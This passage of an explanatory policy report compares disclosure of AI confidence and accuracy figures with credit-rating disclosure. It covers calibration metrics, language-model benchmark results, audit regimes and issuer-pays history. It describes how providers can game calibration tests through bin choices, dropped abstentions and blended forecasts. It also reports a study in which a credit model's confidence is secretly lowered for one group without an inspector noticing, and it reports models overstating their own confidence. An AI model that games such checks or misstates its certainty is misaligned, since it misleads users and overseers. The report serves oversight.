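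From January 2025, software developers had to let users see 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied. These included its purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, and how valid and fair its predictions had been in testing. The rule did not set a minimum accuracy or specify which metrics to use. Doctors and hospitals had to judge the tools for themselves from this information, much as investors did with the first Exhibit 1.

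The health department proposed dropping these descriptions in December 2025, less than a year after developers had to start providing them, as part of a plan to cut certification requirements. The rating agencies' disclosure duty has lasted much longer, but Congress imposed it by statute, whereas the department created this one by regulation and can remove it the same way.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence on AI medical devices before they are sold. It clears most of them after comparing each one with a device already on the market. Manufacturers give the FDA their test results, and the public can usually read a summary, though some summaries include more performance data than others.

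In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals, test it in relevant groups of patients, and describe it clearly on the label. The draft included a sample model card. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, even when final.

A confidence interval is also different from a confidence score. If the X-ray system gets 900 of 1,000 images right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 88% to 92%. A hospital can use this interval to judge how precisely the test measured the system's overall accuracy, but not whether the verdict on a particular patient is correct.

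The FDA has been less definite than Europe about performance after sale. European law requires monitoring, although the template for it is still pending. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect a decline.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City already requires some companies to publish figures about AI systems. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

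The summary compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. This ratio doesn't measure accuracy or confidence, since it doesn't show whether the tool chose good employees. But because companies decide for themselves whether they have to publish the summary, the law does test whether they will publish unflattering numbers.

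The city's rules cover a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example if its score counts for more than any other factor. An employer can conclude that its recruiters give the score less weight, and so publish nothing. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't see how the recruiters decide.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The paper calls this result "null compliance" because a missing report does not show which explanation is true.

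The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. One company could account for several of these, but the gap still suggests that the department was missing violations.

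Candidates could not easily complain, because those who never received a notice might not know that a tool was involved. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to ask about the tools, operators failed to direct three-quarters of the calls correctly.

Providers in the EU can similarly judge whether their own systems are exempt from the high-risk rules. A system with an Annex III use is exempt if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider that claims an exemption must register the system in the EU database and state which exemption it relies on. Researchers will therefore be able to list the companies that claim to be exempt, which Wright and colleagues could not do in New York.

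But the July 2026 amendment removed the requirement for a short summary of the reasons, so a researcher will be able to see that a provider considers its hiring tool a narrow procedural aid, but not why. A provider that neither registers its system nor declares its accuracy will be as hard to identify as a New York employer that posts no audit on its website.

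## How AI confidence is measured and how the figures can mislead

An AI provider can publish either of two standard figures to show that its confidence scores deserve trust. Expected calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the observed frequencies. The Brier score measures the error of each prediction, so it also depends on how well the system separates likely cases from unlikely ones. A provider can make either figure look good without stating anything false.

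### Calibration error and the Brier score

To calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE, a tester sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, such as 80% to 90%. In each bin, the tester compares the average stated probability with the share of predicted events that happened. The ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |f(b) − c(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, f(b) is the share of events in the bin that happened and c(b) is the bin's average stated probability. One of the X-ray systems described earlier attaches 99% confidence to every verdict and gets 90% right. All its verdicts fall in one bin with a gap of nine percentage points, so its ECE is 0.09.

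The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p(i) − y(i))²

For case i, p(i) is the stated probability, and y(i) is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

A system can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for telling patients apart. Suppose 1,000 patients leave a hospital and 100 of them return within a month. One system gives every patient a 10% chance of returning. Its ECE is zero because 10% do return, but a nurse can't use it to decide whom to call. Another system gives 800 patients a 2% chance, and 16 of them return. It gives the other 200 a 42% chance, and 84 of them return. Its ECE is also zero, but a nurse with time for 200 calls could use it to reach 84 of the 100 patients who return.

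The Brier score does distinguish these systems. In a calibrated group with probability p, the average squared error is p × (1 − p).

| Stated chance of returning | ECE | Calculation of the Brier score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0.10 × 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 2% for 800 patients, 42% for 200 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.42 × 0.58 | 0.064 |

Foster and Hart (2023) give an extreme case in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a system can bring its ECE close to zero by giving the overall average every time.

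The Brier score also rewards honesty, because forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.30.

A Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how common the event is. If only 1% of patients return, a system that gives every patient a 1% chance scores 0.0099, which is close to the perfect score of 0. A provider should therefore publish the score of this constant forecast beside its own.

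### How language models' confidence compares with their results

Much of the recent evidence on AI confidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three ways in which these models express confidence: the probabilities they assign to each piece of text, which most users do not see, the percentages they state when asked, and their hedges or refusals. A model can be well calibrated in one of these ways and badly in another, so anyone who publishes a figure should state which one the tester measured.

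In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. In one set, a model had to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was close. Official life tables supplied the true chance. When "close" meant within one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. Models built to reason before answering were much better calibrated on this set, with an average expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

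ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The paper concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but its evidence for this is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% right, and its Brier score of 0.103 matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, the supposed winner. A human volunteer is a better example of the difference. The volunteer got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, almost as good as the best models, by being less confident about the answers that turned out wrong.

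Models can be far more overconfident about harder work. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). After about three weeks of work, it had solved nine of the 87 that proved to be clearly stated and still open. That is a remarkable result in mathematics, but the model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

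| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The expected calibration error was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 50% would have produced. The scores were still useful for ranking. A solved conjecture scored higher than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, so a mathematician could have used the scores to decide where to start. Rating agencies similarly defend their grades as rankings rather than probabilities.

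The study's design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. A forecaster that selects only the cases it rates above 50% will select many it has overrated, and nobody observed how the model would have done on conjectures it rated lower.

Sometimes a model's stated confidence doesn't even rank its right answers above its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one narrow task, guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers.

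Good calibration is possible, at least where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper by the developers of a decision model, reports that the model had an average confidence of 82.6% and an accuracy of 81.5%. Its ECE of 0.02 was the lowest among the ten highest-ranked models on the same test. But three slightly more accurate models had better Brier scores, so a buyer's choice could depend on which measure the provider published.

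Large developers seldom publish either. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) found no calibration figures in many later reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in nine recent reports. The newest models in these reviews include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the reviews do not cover the releases of autumn 2026. Rating agencies published default studies voluntarily for decades, whereas AI developers have mostly not continued to publish calibration figures. Neither review establishes why, but the GPT-4 report showed that training a model to be more helpful in conversation can damage its calibration, so newer curves might have looked bad.

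### Right once or right every time

Accuracy figures usually describe a single attempt at each question, but a user may need the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in families of four, with the same task but different details. From six attempts at each question, the Google researchers calculated how often a model would get all four questions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

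| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | All 16, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is the single-try accuracy raised to the power of 16. The actual results are better because errors cluster on particular questions rather than occurring at random. But asking again will not help with questions that a model always gets wrong, which on average accounted for about half of the shortfall. Questions that a model got right only some of the time accounted for the rest.

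The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these failure rates are not typical of easy questions. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the top models did on a single try, and nobody tested whether people would answer correctly on all 16 attempts.

A company that uses a model for a process with many steps can't rely on the model's single-try accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on a single try but by more than 29 points over 16 tries. A provider that reports accuracy should therefore state how many tries the figure covers and publish a figure for repeated success beside it.

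### Bins, test data and pooled groups

The choice of bins can hide a calibration error. Suppose a system gives 500 answers with 95% confidence and 500 with 85%, and gets 90% of each set right. With bins ten points wide, the two sets fall into separate bins, each with a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.05. With bins 20 points wide, all the answers fall into one bin where average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero.

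There is no agreed number of bins. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten, Michael and colleagues used eleven, with a separate one for complete certainty, and Khaitan and colleagues used five. A provider should choose the bins before the test and publish the number of cases, average confidence and accuracy for each. Readers can then merge bins to see whether the result changes. Merging would not change the result in the study of conjectures, because the model was overconfident in every bin, so no opposite errors would cancel out.

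Favourable test data can hide overconfidence too. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, but underconfident on easier ones, such as science trivia. Suppose a system is overconfident by ten percentage points on hard cases and underconfident by five on easy ones. If the test has two easy cases for every hard one, average confidence will equal average accuracy. But at a specialist hospital that receives only hard cases, the system will be overconfident by ten points.

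A test is also too easy if the system has already seen the answers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) notes that MMLU, a widely used test, draws on practice exams available online, where developers also collect training data. Memorised answers raise accuracy on the test and make high confidence look justified. Keeping the questions secret reduces this problem, but customers then have to trust whoever wrote them. Providers should disclose where the test cases came from, whether they could have been in the training data, and how results differ between easy and hard cases.

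Pooling results from different groups can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the X-ray system gives all 1,000 of its verdicts 90% confidence. It is right for 760 of 800 adults (95%) and 140 of 200 children (70%). Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but doctors treating children would trust it far too much. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova, 2024) gives a real example from face recognition, where overall accuracy concealed much worse results for people with darker skin.

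The remedy is to report calibration for each group, along with the number of cases, because a small group can show a large error by chance. The relevant groups may also be kinds of task. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on all 16 tries for 97.5% of the mathematical and rule-following task families but only 69.9% of the visual ones. Combining different groups has misled investors in the same way, when one letter grade covered both companies and mortgage securities.

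### Versions, conditions and replacements

A developer may test many versions of a system and publish the best one's score. Some of that version's advantage will be luck. Suppose 20 versions are each right 90% of the time, and the developer tests each on 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 91.8% on average. With 200 cases, it will be about 94%. In practice the versions will share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

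Customers can judge this only if the developer discloses how many versions it tested. A better rule is for the developer to choose a version using one set of cases, test it once on a fresh set, and publish the result from the fresh set.

Even an honestly reported result may not hold under different conditions. Suppose the system for predicting hospital returns moves to a hospital where 20% of patients come back instead of 10%. It still gives a 42% chance of returning to 84% of the patients who come back and 13% of those who don't. But 62% of the patients given a 42% chance now return, as do more than 4% of those given a 2% chance. The system separates returning patients from the others as well as before, but its probabilities are too low.

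Results also depend on the model's settings. Many language models let the customer choose how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and more reasoning costs more. When Kelly and colleagues reduced this setting from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, the model's success over 16 tries fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, and on mathematical and rule-following questions it fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A customer who buys the low setting based on results for the high one will be badly misled.

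Long conversations and messy documents can also make models overconfident. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* describes models that keep expressing high confidence as a conversation grows, even as they lose track of what came earlier. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models' answers when the evidence was clean and when it was buried. The models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often.

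A provider should therefore publish the settings, the type of input and the share of positive cases in its test, along with results for any other conditions in which it expects customers to use the system. A deployer can then check whether its own conditions match, and test a sample of its own cases if they don't.

The system may also change after the test. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their exam, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Customers who kept requesting the old model would have received the new one's answers, and any accuracy figure for the old model would no longer have applied.

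A new model version may be better or worse than the one it replaces. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded over 16 tries in 73.7% of families, compared with 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. But in ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score of all 15 models, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest. Providers should publish each figure with the exact model version and the date of the test. When a provider replaces that version, it should stop using the figure until it has repeated the test on the new one.

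### When the system withholds an answer

A system that abstains on difficult cases can report a much higher accuracy on the rest. Suppose a system receives 1,000 X-rays, withholds a verdict on 200 and gets 760 of the other 800 right. If it had been forced to answer, it would have got 100 of the withheld cases right too. Its provider could calculate any of these figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
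|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the cases it answered | 760/800 | 95% |
| Accuracy if it had answered everything | 860/1,000 | 86% |
| Accuracy on the withheld cases | 100/200 | 50% |
| Share of cases it answered | 800/1,000 | 80% |
| Correct verdicts as a share of all cases | 760/1,000 | 76% |

A provider that advertises only the 95% will appear to beat a competitor that answers every case and gets 90% right, although the competitor is more accurate on the full set. Withholding answers on the 200 cases may still be the right decision, because the system would do no better than a coin toss on them and a doctor can examine them instead. But the hospital needs to know that it must pay for 200 extra readings.

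GLiDE's results have the same pattern. Its confidence was above 0.9 for 56% of its answers, and 97.4% of those were right, compared with 81.5% of all its answers. This implies that about 61% of the rest were right. The paper discloses both the accuracy and the share of answers it applies to, and any provider should report at least these two figures.

When rating agencies adjust default rates for withdrawn ratings, they assume that the missing borrowers are as risky as the others. Leaving out the cases that an AI system declines to answer relies on a similar assumption, which is false because the system is designed to decline the cases in which it has least confidence. However, an AI provider can usually force the system to answer those cases during a test and count the errors, whereas an agency may never find out what happened to a borrower it stopped rating.

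Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, because excluding refusals would have made the models that refused most often on hard questions look better than they were. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded over 16 tries in 63.0% of families. Counting refusals as correct would have raised this to 67.4%.

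There can also be good reasons to exclude cases after a test. Khaitan and colleagues removed 13 of their 100 conjectures, some because they were already solved and others because the wording was faulty. The success rate fell from 13% to 10.3% as a result. They published both rates and the reason for each exclusion, so readers can judge whether the exclusions were fair.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research showing that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing. A test could instead give one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus three for a wrong answer. Answering would then raise a model's expected score only if its chance of being right, p, was above 75%, because the expected score from answering, p − 3 × (1 − p), is positive only above that level.

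### Deliberately understated confidence

Abstention also creates an opportunity for discrimination. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could have its system mark them as uncertain instead of rejecting them. Those applicants would face extra checks and delays until many gave up, while the official rejection rate stayed low.

Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, showed that an institution can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group without making the model less accurate. In one experiment, they lowered a credit model's confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Overall accuracy went from 91.7% to 91.8%. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, which an inspector might not notice. But in the confidence bin that contained the targeted applicants,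 the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.11.

A rule that requires results for each confidence bin could therefore expose manipulation that the average conceals. It works only if the test data include enough people from the targeted group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed such people from the data, the manipulation became harder to detect. Ordinary training errors can also produce a large gap between confidence and accuracy, so a gap doesn't prove bad intent.

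A provider normally gains by overstating its AI's confidence, as a credit-rating agency paid by issuers gains by giving generous ratings. But where uncertainty is a reason to delay or deny a service, the operator can gain by understating the AI's confidence.

### How to pass a calibration test without being informative

Forecasters can also game a calibration test by changing their predictions. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about what causes the events. The forecaster only needs to see each outcome before making the next forecast and to choose forecasts partly at random.

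The randomness matters because an opponent can always make a predictable forecaster fail. An opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts are always badly wrong. If the forecaster chooses partly at random, the opponent can't know the forecast in advance, and the forecaster can use past errors to bring the stated probabilities into line with the results.

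*Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) tested a method of this kind on hourly rain data from Pittsburgh for 2008 to 2012. After about 2,000 forecasts, the method gave a 35% chance of rain for every hour. The forecasts looked calibrated, but they couldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

According to *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), ignorant forecasters can also pass several stricter versions of the test that check calibration on selected parts of the record. The paper constructs a different test that they can't be sure of passing.

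*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert who knows the risks can hide some of that knowledge and stay calibrated by blending honest forecasts into less informative averages. Suppose an expert knows that 100 loans have no risk of default and another 100 each have a 10% risk, and a bank will buy any loan with a stated risk of 5% or less. If the expert forecasts honestly, the bank will buy only the safe loans. If the expert instead states a 5% risk for all 200, the bank will buy them all. About ten will default, which matches the 5% forecast, so the expert is still calibrated. An expert paid by the sellers would prefer the blended forecasts, and the published record would still look excellent.

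Researchers have tried to design calibration measures that don't reward such behaviour. They call a measure "truthful" if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected score by stating them, a requirement that goes back to *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024). The standard ECE is far from truthful. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities all differ and lie between one third and two thirds. If the tester groups only identical forecasts, each honest forecast is alone in its group and differs from its outcome, which is either 0 or 1, by at least a third. The honest forecaster therefore has an ECE of at least a third, while a forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE close to zero.

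Hartline and colleagues proved that, on all the earlier measures they knew of, a forecaster never does worse by replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts. They then designed a measure that rewards honesty. For each possible cut-off, it splits the forecasts into two groups, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes in each group, and squares the two totals. It then averages the results over all the cut-offs. Part of the expected score depends on the forecasts' errors, and the rest comes from luck. The part from luck is the same whatever the forecaster says, so honest forecasts get the lowest expected score.

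That proof covers forecasts made together before any outcome is known, as in a provider's test before sale. In use, the forecaster learns results along the way. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes how a forecaster could use those results to repair a bad record. Suppose rain has a 50% chance on each of 100 days, then is impossible for 100 days and certain for another 100. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. If it happens to rain on 55 of the first 100 days, the 50% forecasts look slightly too low. A dishonest forecaster can also say 50% on ten of the days when rain is impossible. It has then rained on 55 of the 110 days given a 50% forecast, and the ECE is exactly zero.

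The Brier score reveals this trick because each false 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the total squared error, raising the average from 0.083 to 0.092. But Gokul and colleagues proved that no sound calibration measure can completely remove the incentive to make false forecasts when forecasts come one after another. They also showed how to make the possible gain extremely small in a long record, so this limit matters little in practice. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) identifies a further conflict between truthfulness and measures that guarantee good decisions by people who use the forecasts.

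It is more urgent for providers to publish the Brier score beside the ECE than to adopt a new calibration measure, because even a perfectly truthful calibration measure gives little reward for separating risky cases from safe ones.

### How AI records differ from default records

An AI system can build a record much faster than a rating agency. Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. Companies rated AAA are so rare that an agency may need decades to collect that many cases, but an X-ray system that reads 300 images a day reads that many in ten days. Confirming the diagnoses may take months, but that is still much less than the ten years needed to measure a ten-year default rate.

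AI confidence scores are also explicit probabilities, so a tester can check their calibration without guessing what a grade was supposed to mean. A provider can test a new version on thousands of old X-rays, whereas a rating agency that regraded the mortgage securities of 2006 would already know which ones failed. AI tests lose this advantage if the old cases and their answers were in the training data.

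Even a large number of cases can be falsely reassuring, because their errors may share a cause. One faulty update can affect every hospital that uses the system on the same day. A second system may not provide an independent check either. In one family of four questions that Kelly and colleagues tested, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but the models had little trouble with the other three.

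AI records are harder to use because models are replaced so quickly. *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026, covers 18 models, 16 of which came out after the researchers finished writing the questions in late July. A model may be withdrawn before anyone can collect a year of results, so most of a provider's long-run record will concern systems it no longer sells. Rating agencies change their methods too, but much more slowly, so a company's rating from five years ago is still some evidence of how the agency works.

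For some AI systems, part of the record of outcomes will never exist. Suppose a hiring tool gives 100 applicants an 80% chance of doing the job well and another 900 a 20% chance. The employer hires the 100, and 80 of them do well, so the tool appears perfectly calibrated. If 60% of the rejected applicants would also have done well, the true ECE is 0.36, but the employer cannot discover this from its records. Rating agencies have a smaller version of this problem, because a company with a junk grade can usually still borrow, and investors normally find out if it defaults.

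A prediction can also change the outcome it describes. Suppose a hospital's AI system estimates that each of 100 patients has a 60% chance of developing sepsis, doctors treat them early, and 20 develop it. The system looks overconfident by 40 percentage points, although 60% may have been the correct risk without early treatment. If the provider lowered the scores to 20% to match, doctors might stop treating such patients early, and more of them would fall ill.

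An employer could learn about the missing outcomes by hiring a few low-scoring applicants at random and tracking whether about 20% of those scored at 20% succeed. But the employer would have to hire some people against its tool's recommendation, and in medicine, withholding treatment to test a prediction would usually be unethical. Where nobody can run such a trial, a provider should state which outcomes are missing and limit its calibration figures to the cases whose results it can observe.

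## Who checks AI confidence figures and what follows when they are wrong

A provider that publishes every required figure may still have calculated the figures badly or made them up. Anyone who wants to check them needs access to the system or its results, and somebody has to pay for the work.

### Four ways to check a figure

The provider can vouch for its own figure or hire an auditor to check it. A public body can test every competing system on the same hidden data, or outsiders can recalculate the figure from records of individual cases.

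| Who checks | Access needed | Cost | Privacy limits | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Its own test results | Low, because it tests the system anyway | Few, since the data stay where they are | It chooses a flattering test |
| A paid auditor | The system, test logs and staff | High, and the client usually pays | A confidentiality agreement protects the data but can also hide the findings | The auditor goes easy on the client |
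| A public body | A working copy of every system | Public staff, computers and a supply of new cases | The body needs a legal right to hold the test data | The test leaves out something important for every system at once |
| Outsiders with case records | The score, outcome, date and system version for each case | Low for the calculation, high for tracking outcomes | Records without names can still identify people | The records are incomplete, or nobody does the work |

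The EU AI Act relies mostly on the first arrangement, and so does the SEC for default rates. Hiring an auditor helps only if the client can't control what the auditor reports. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of HireVue, a hiring-software company that commissioned an audit from a consultancy and then managed how the results were released.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public test. Developers send NIST their face-recognition software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. Customers can compare the error rates directly because every system is tested on the same photographs. But until 2019, according to Raji and colleagues, NIST's regular tests did not measure differences between demographic groups, so for years they did not show that Asian and African American people were up to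 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. An outside audit, Gender Shades, had drawn attention to the problem.

NIST's tests of face-matching software measure error rates rather than calibration, because the software usually returns a similarity score, not a probability. A public body could run similar tests of calibration by recording the confidence score attached to each answer. It would also have to check that developers submit the same version they sell.

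Hiding a test's questions doesn't guarantee that the test is useful. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which six AI developers compete for customers partly on published scores. They assumed hidden tests reward a slightly different mix of skills from public ones. When all 13 tests were hidden, the gap between the scores and how well the models served customers shrank on ten tests but widened on three. On a clinical test, the hidden version gave more credit for reasoning and less for knowledge, so scores rose although the models were no more useful. Because the researchers chose the mix of skills, this is a warning about test design, not a finding about real tests.

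Outsiders with case records can choose their own bins and groups, so they depend least on the provider's choices. But a patient's cancer, unlike most company defaults, is not usually public, and the age, hospital and scan date of someone with a rare tumour may be enough to identify them. Hospitals could instead publish only the number of cases and errors in each confidence bin, but they might have to leave out the smallest groups, where calibration is often most in doubt. They could also let approved researchers calculate calibration on the hospital's computers and take away only the totals.

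*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems to see when governments do the checking themselves. Public bodies were more involved where information was sensitive, checking was expensive, and the risks were uncertain or could seriously harm third parties. For example, US officials take part in every stage of aircraft certification, but they let private auditors test radio devices and then check the auditors. The study recommends that public bodies help run the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI, which might take hundreds of staff in the EU or the United States. It did not measure which of the nine systems worked best.

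### What happened when S&P started charging issuers

An AI auditor paid by the company it audits has the same conflict of interest as a rating agency paid by issuers. The 1970s provide an unusually good test of how much that conflict matters. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for four years both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's grades on corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's grades were higher until S&P switched to charging issuers, after which S&P's rose to match them. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point and save the issuer roughly $51,000 a year. S&P raised its grades only on bonds where its conflict of interest was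 greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

S&P may have been too harsh before, so its higher grades may be no less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after they began charging issuers. Issuers may share more information with an agency they have hired, which could explain the better predictions but doesn't easily explain why the grade increases went to the bonds with the highest fees.

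CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors are also biased, towards grades that suit their clients' investments. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably harder to fool.

### Would ending issuer-pays make ratings accurate?

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that ratings would be no better if bond issuers stopped paying for them. Sales of new subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost nothing in 2008, so S&P had hardly any new subprime business to win by keeping its existing grades high. Yet in July 2008 it gave investment grades to 39 of the 257 subprime bonds that analysts at the bank UBS correctly expected to lose all their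 principal.

Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts were not good enough at judging credit. He blames the issuer-pays system, because it let S&P make money for decades without that skill, but he thinks changing the system would not bring the skill back.

S&P might also have feared that banks would punish downgrades by taking other work away. Lucas considers this unlikely, because the banks had largely given up on subprime and many investors in other markets insisted on an S&P rating. But he doesn't rule out that S&P was reluctant to downgrade because it meant admitting an earlier mistake, which could be embarrassing or expensive in court. Lucas also worked at UBS until 2008, so he is judging S&P against his own side's successful forecasts. His evidence shows that removing a bad incentive doesn't make an agency competent, but it doesn't show that incompetence was the only problem.

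Lucas also describes two reforms that failed. In 2008 the large agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage deals, so that a strict agency would earn something even if it lost the job. But issuers had no reason to order a review from an agency they knew to be strict. In 2010 the SEC gave agencies access to data on structured finance deals they had not been hired to rate. Lucas thinks this probably produced no independent ratings, since nobody would pay for them. Outsiders with access to AI case records would also need someone to fund their work.

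His own proposal is to limit what an agency earns from issuers to, say, what it earns by selling research to investors. Agencies currently earn about 20 times as much from issuers as from selling research. Under such a limit, they would need to produce research that investors wanted to buy, although they might be tempted to tell investors what they wanted to hear.

### The Franken proposal

In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a board, rather than the issuer, should choose which agency gave a structured finance security its first rating. The issuer would still pay, but an agency could no longer win the job by being lenient. The Senate added the plan to its version of the Dodd-Frank bill.

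The final Act replaced Franken's plan with a study. Afterwards, the SEC was to set up an assignment system only as far as it considered one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff reported in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, they considered assigning the work, changing the 2010 data-sharing programme and finding other ways to pay agencies, then recommended a roundtable. The Center for Financial Stability's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* notes that the report made no definitive recommendation. Franken's plan lapsed because Congress made it optional and the SEC never created the board.

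The plan also had a weakness. If the board assigned work at random for a fixed fee, a careless agency would earn as much as a careful one, and Lucas expects agencies would respond by cutting costs. The board could send more work to agencies with better records, but a mortgage security may take years to default, so the board would often have had to choose before it knew which agencies' ratings were accurate.

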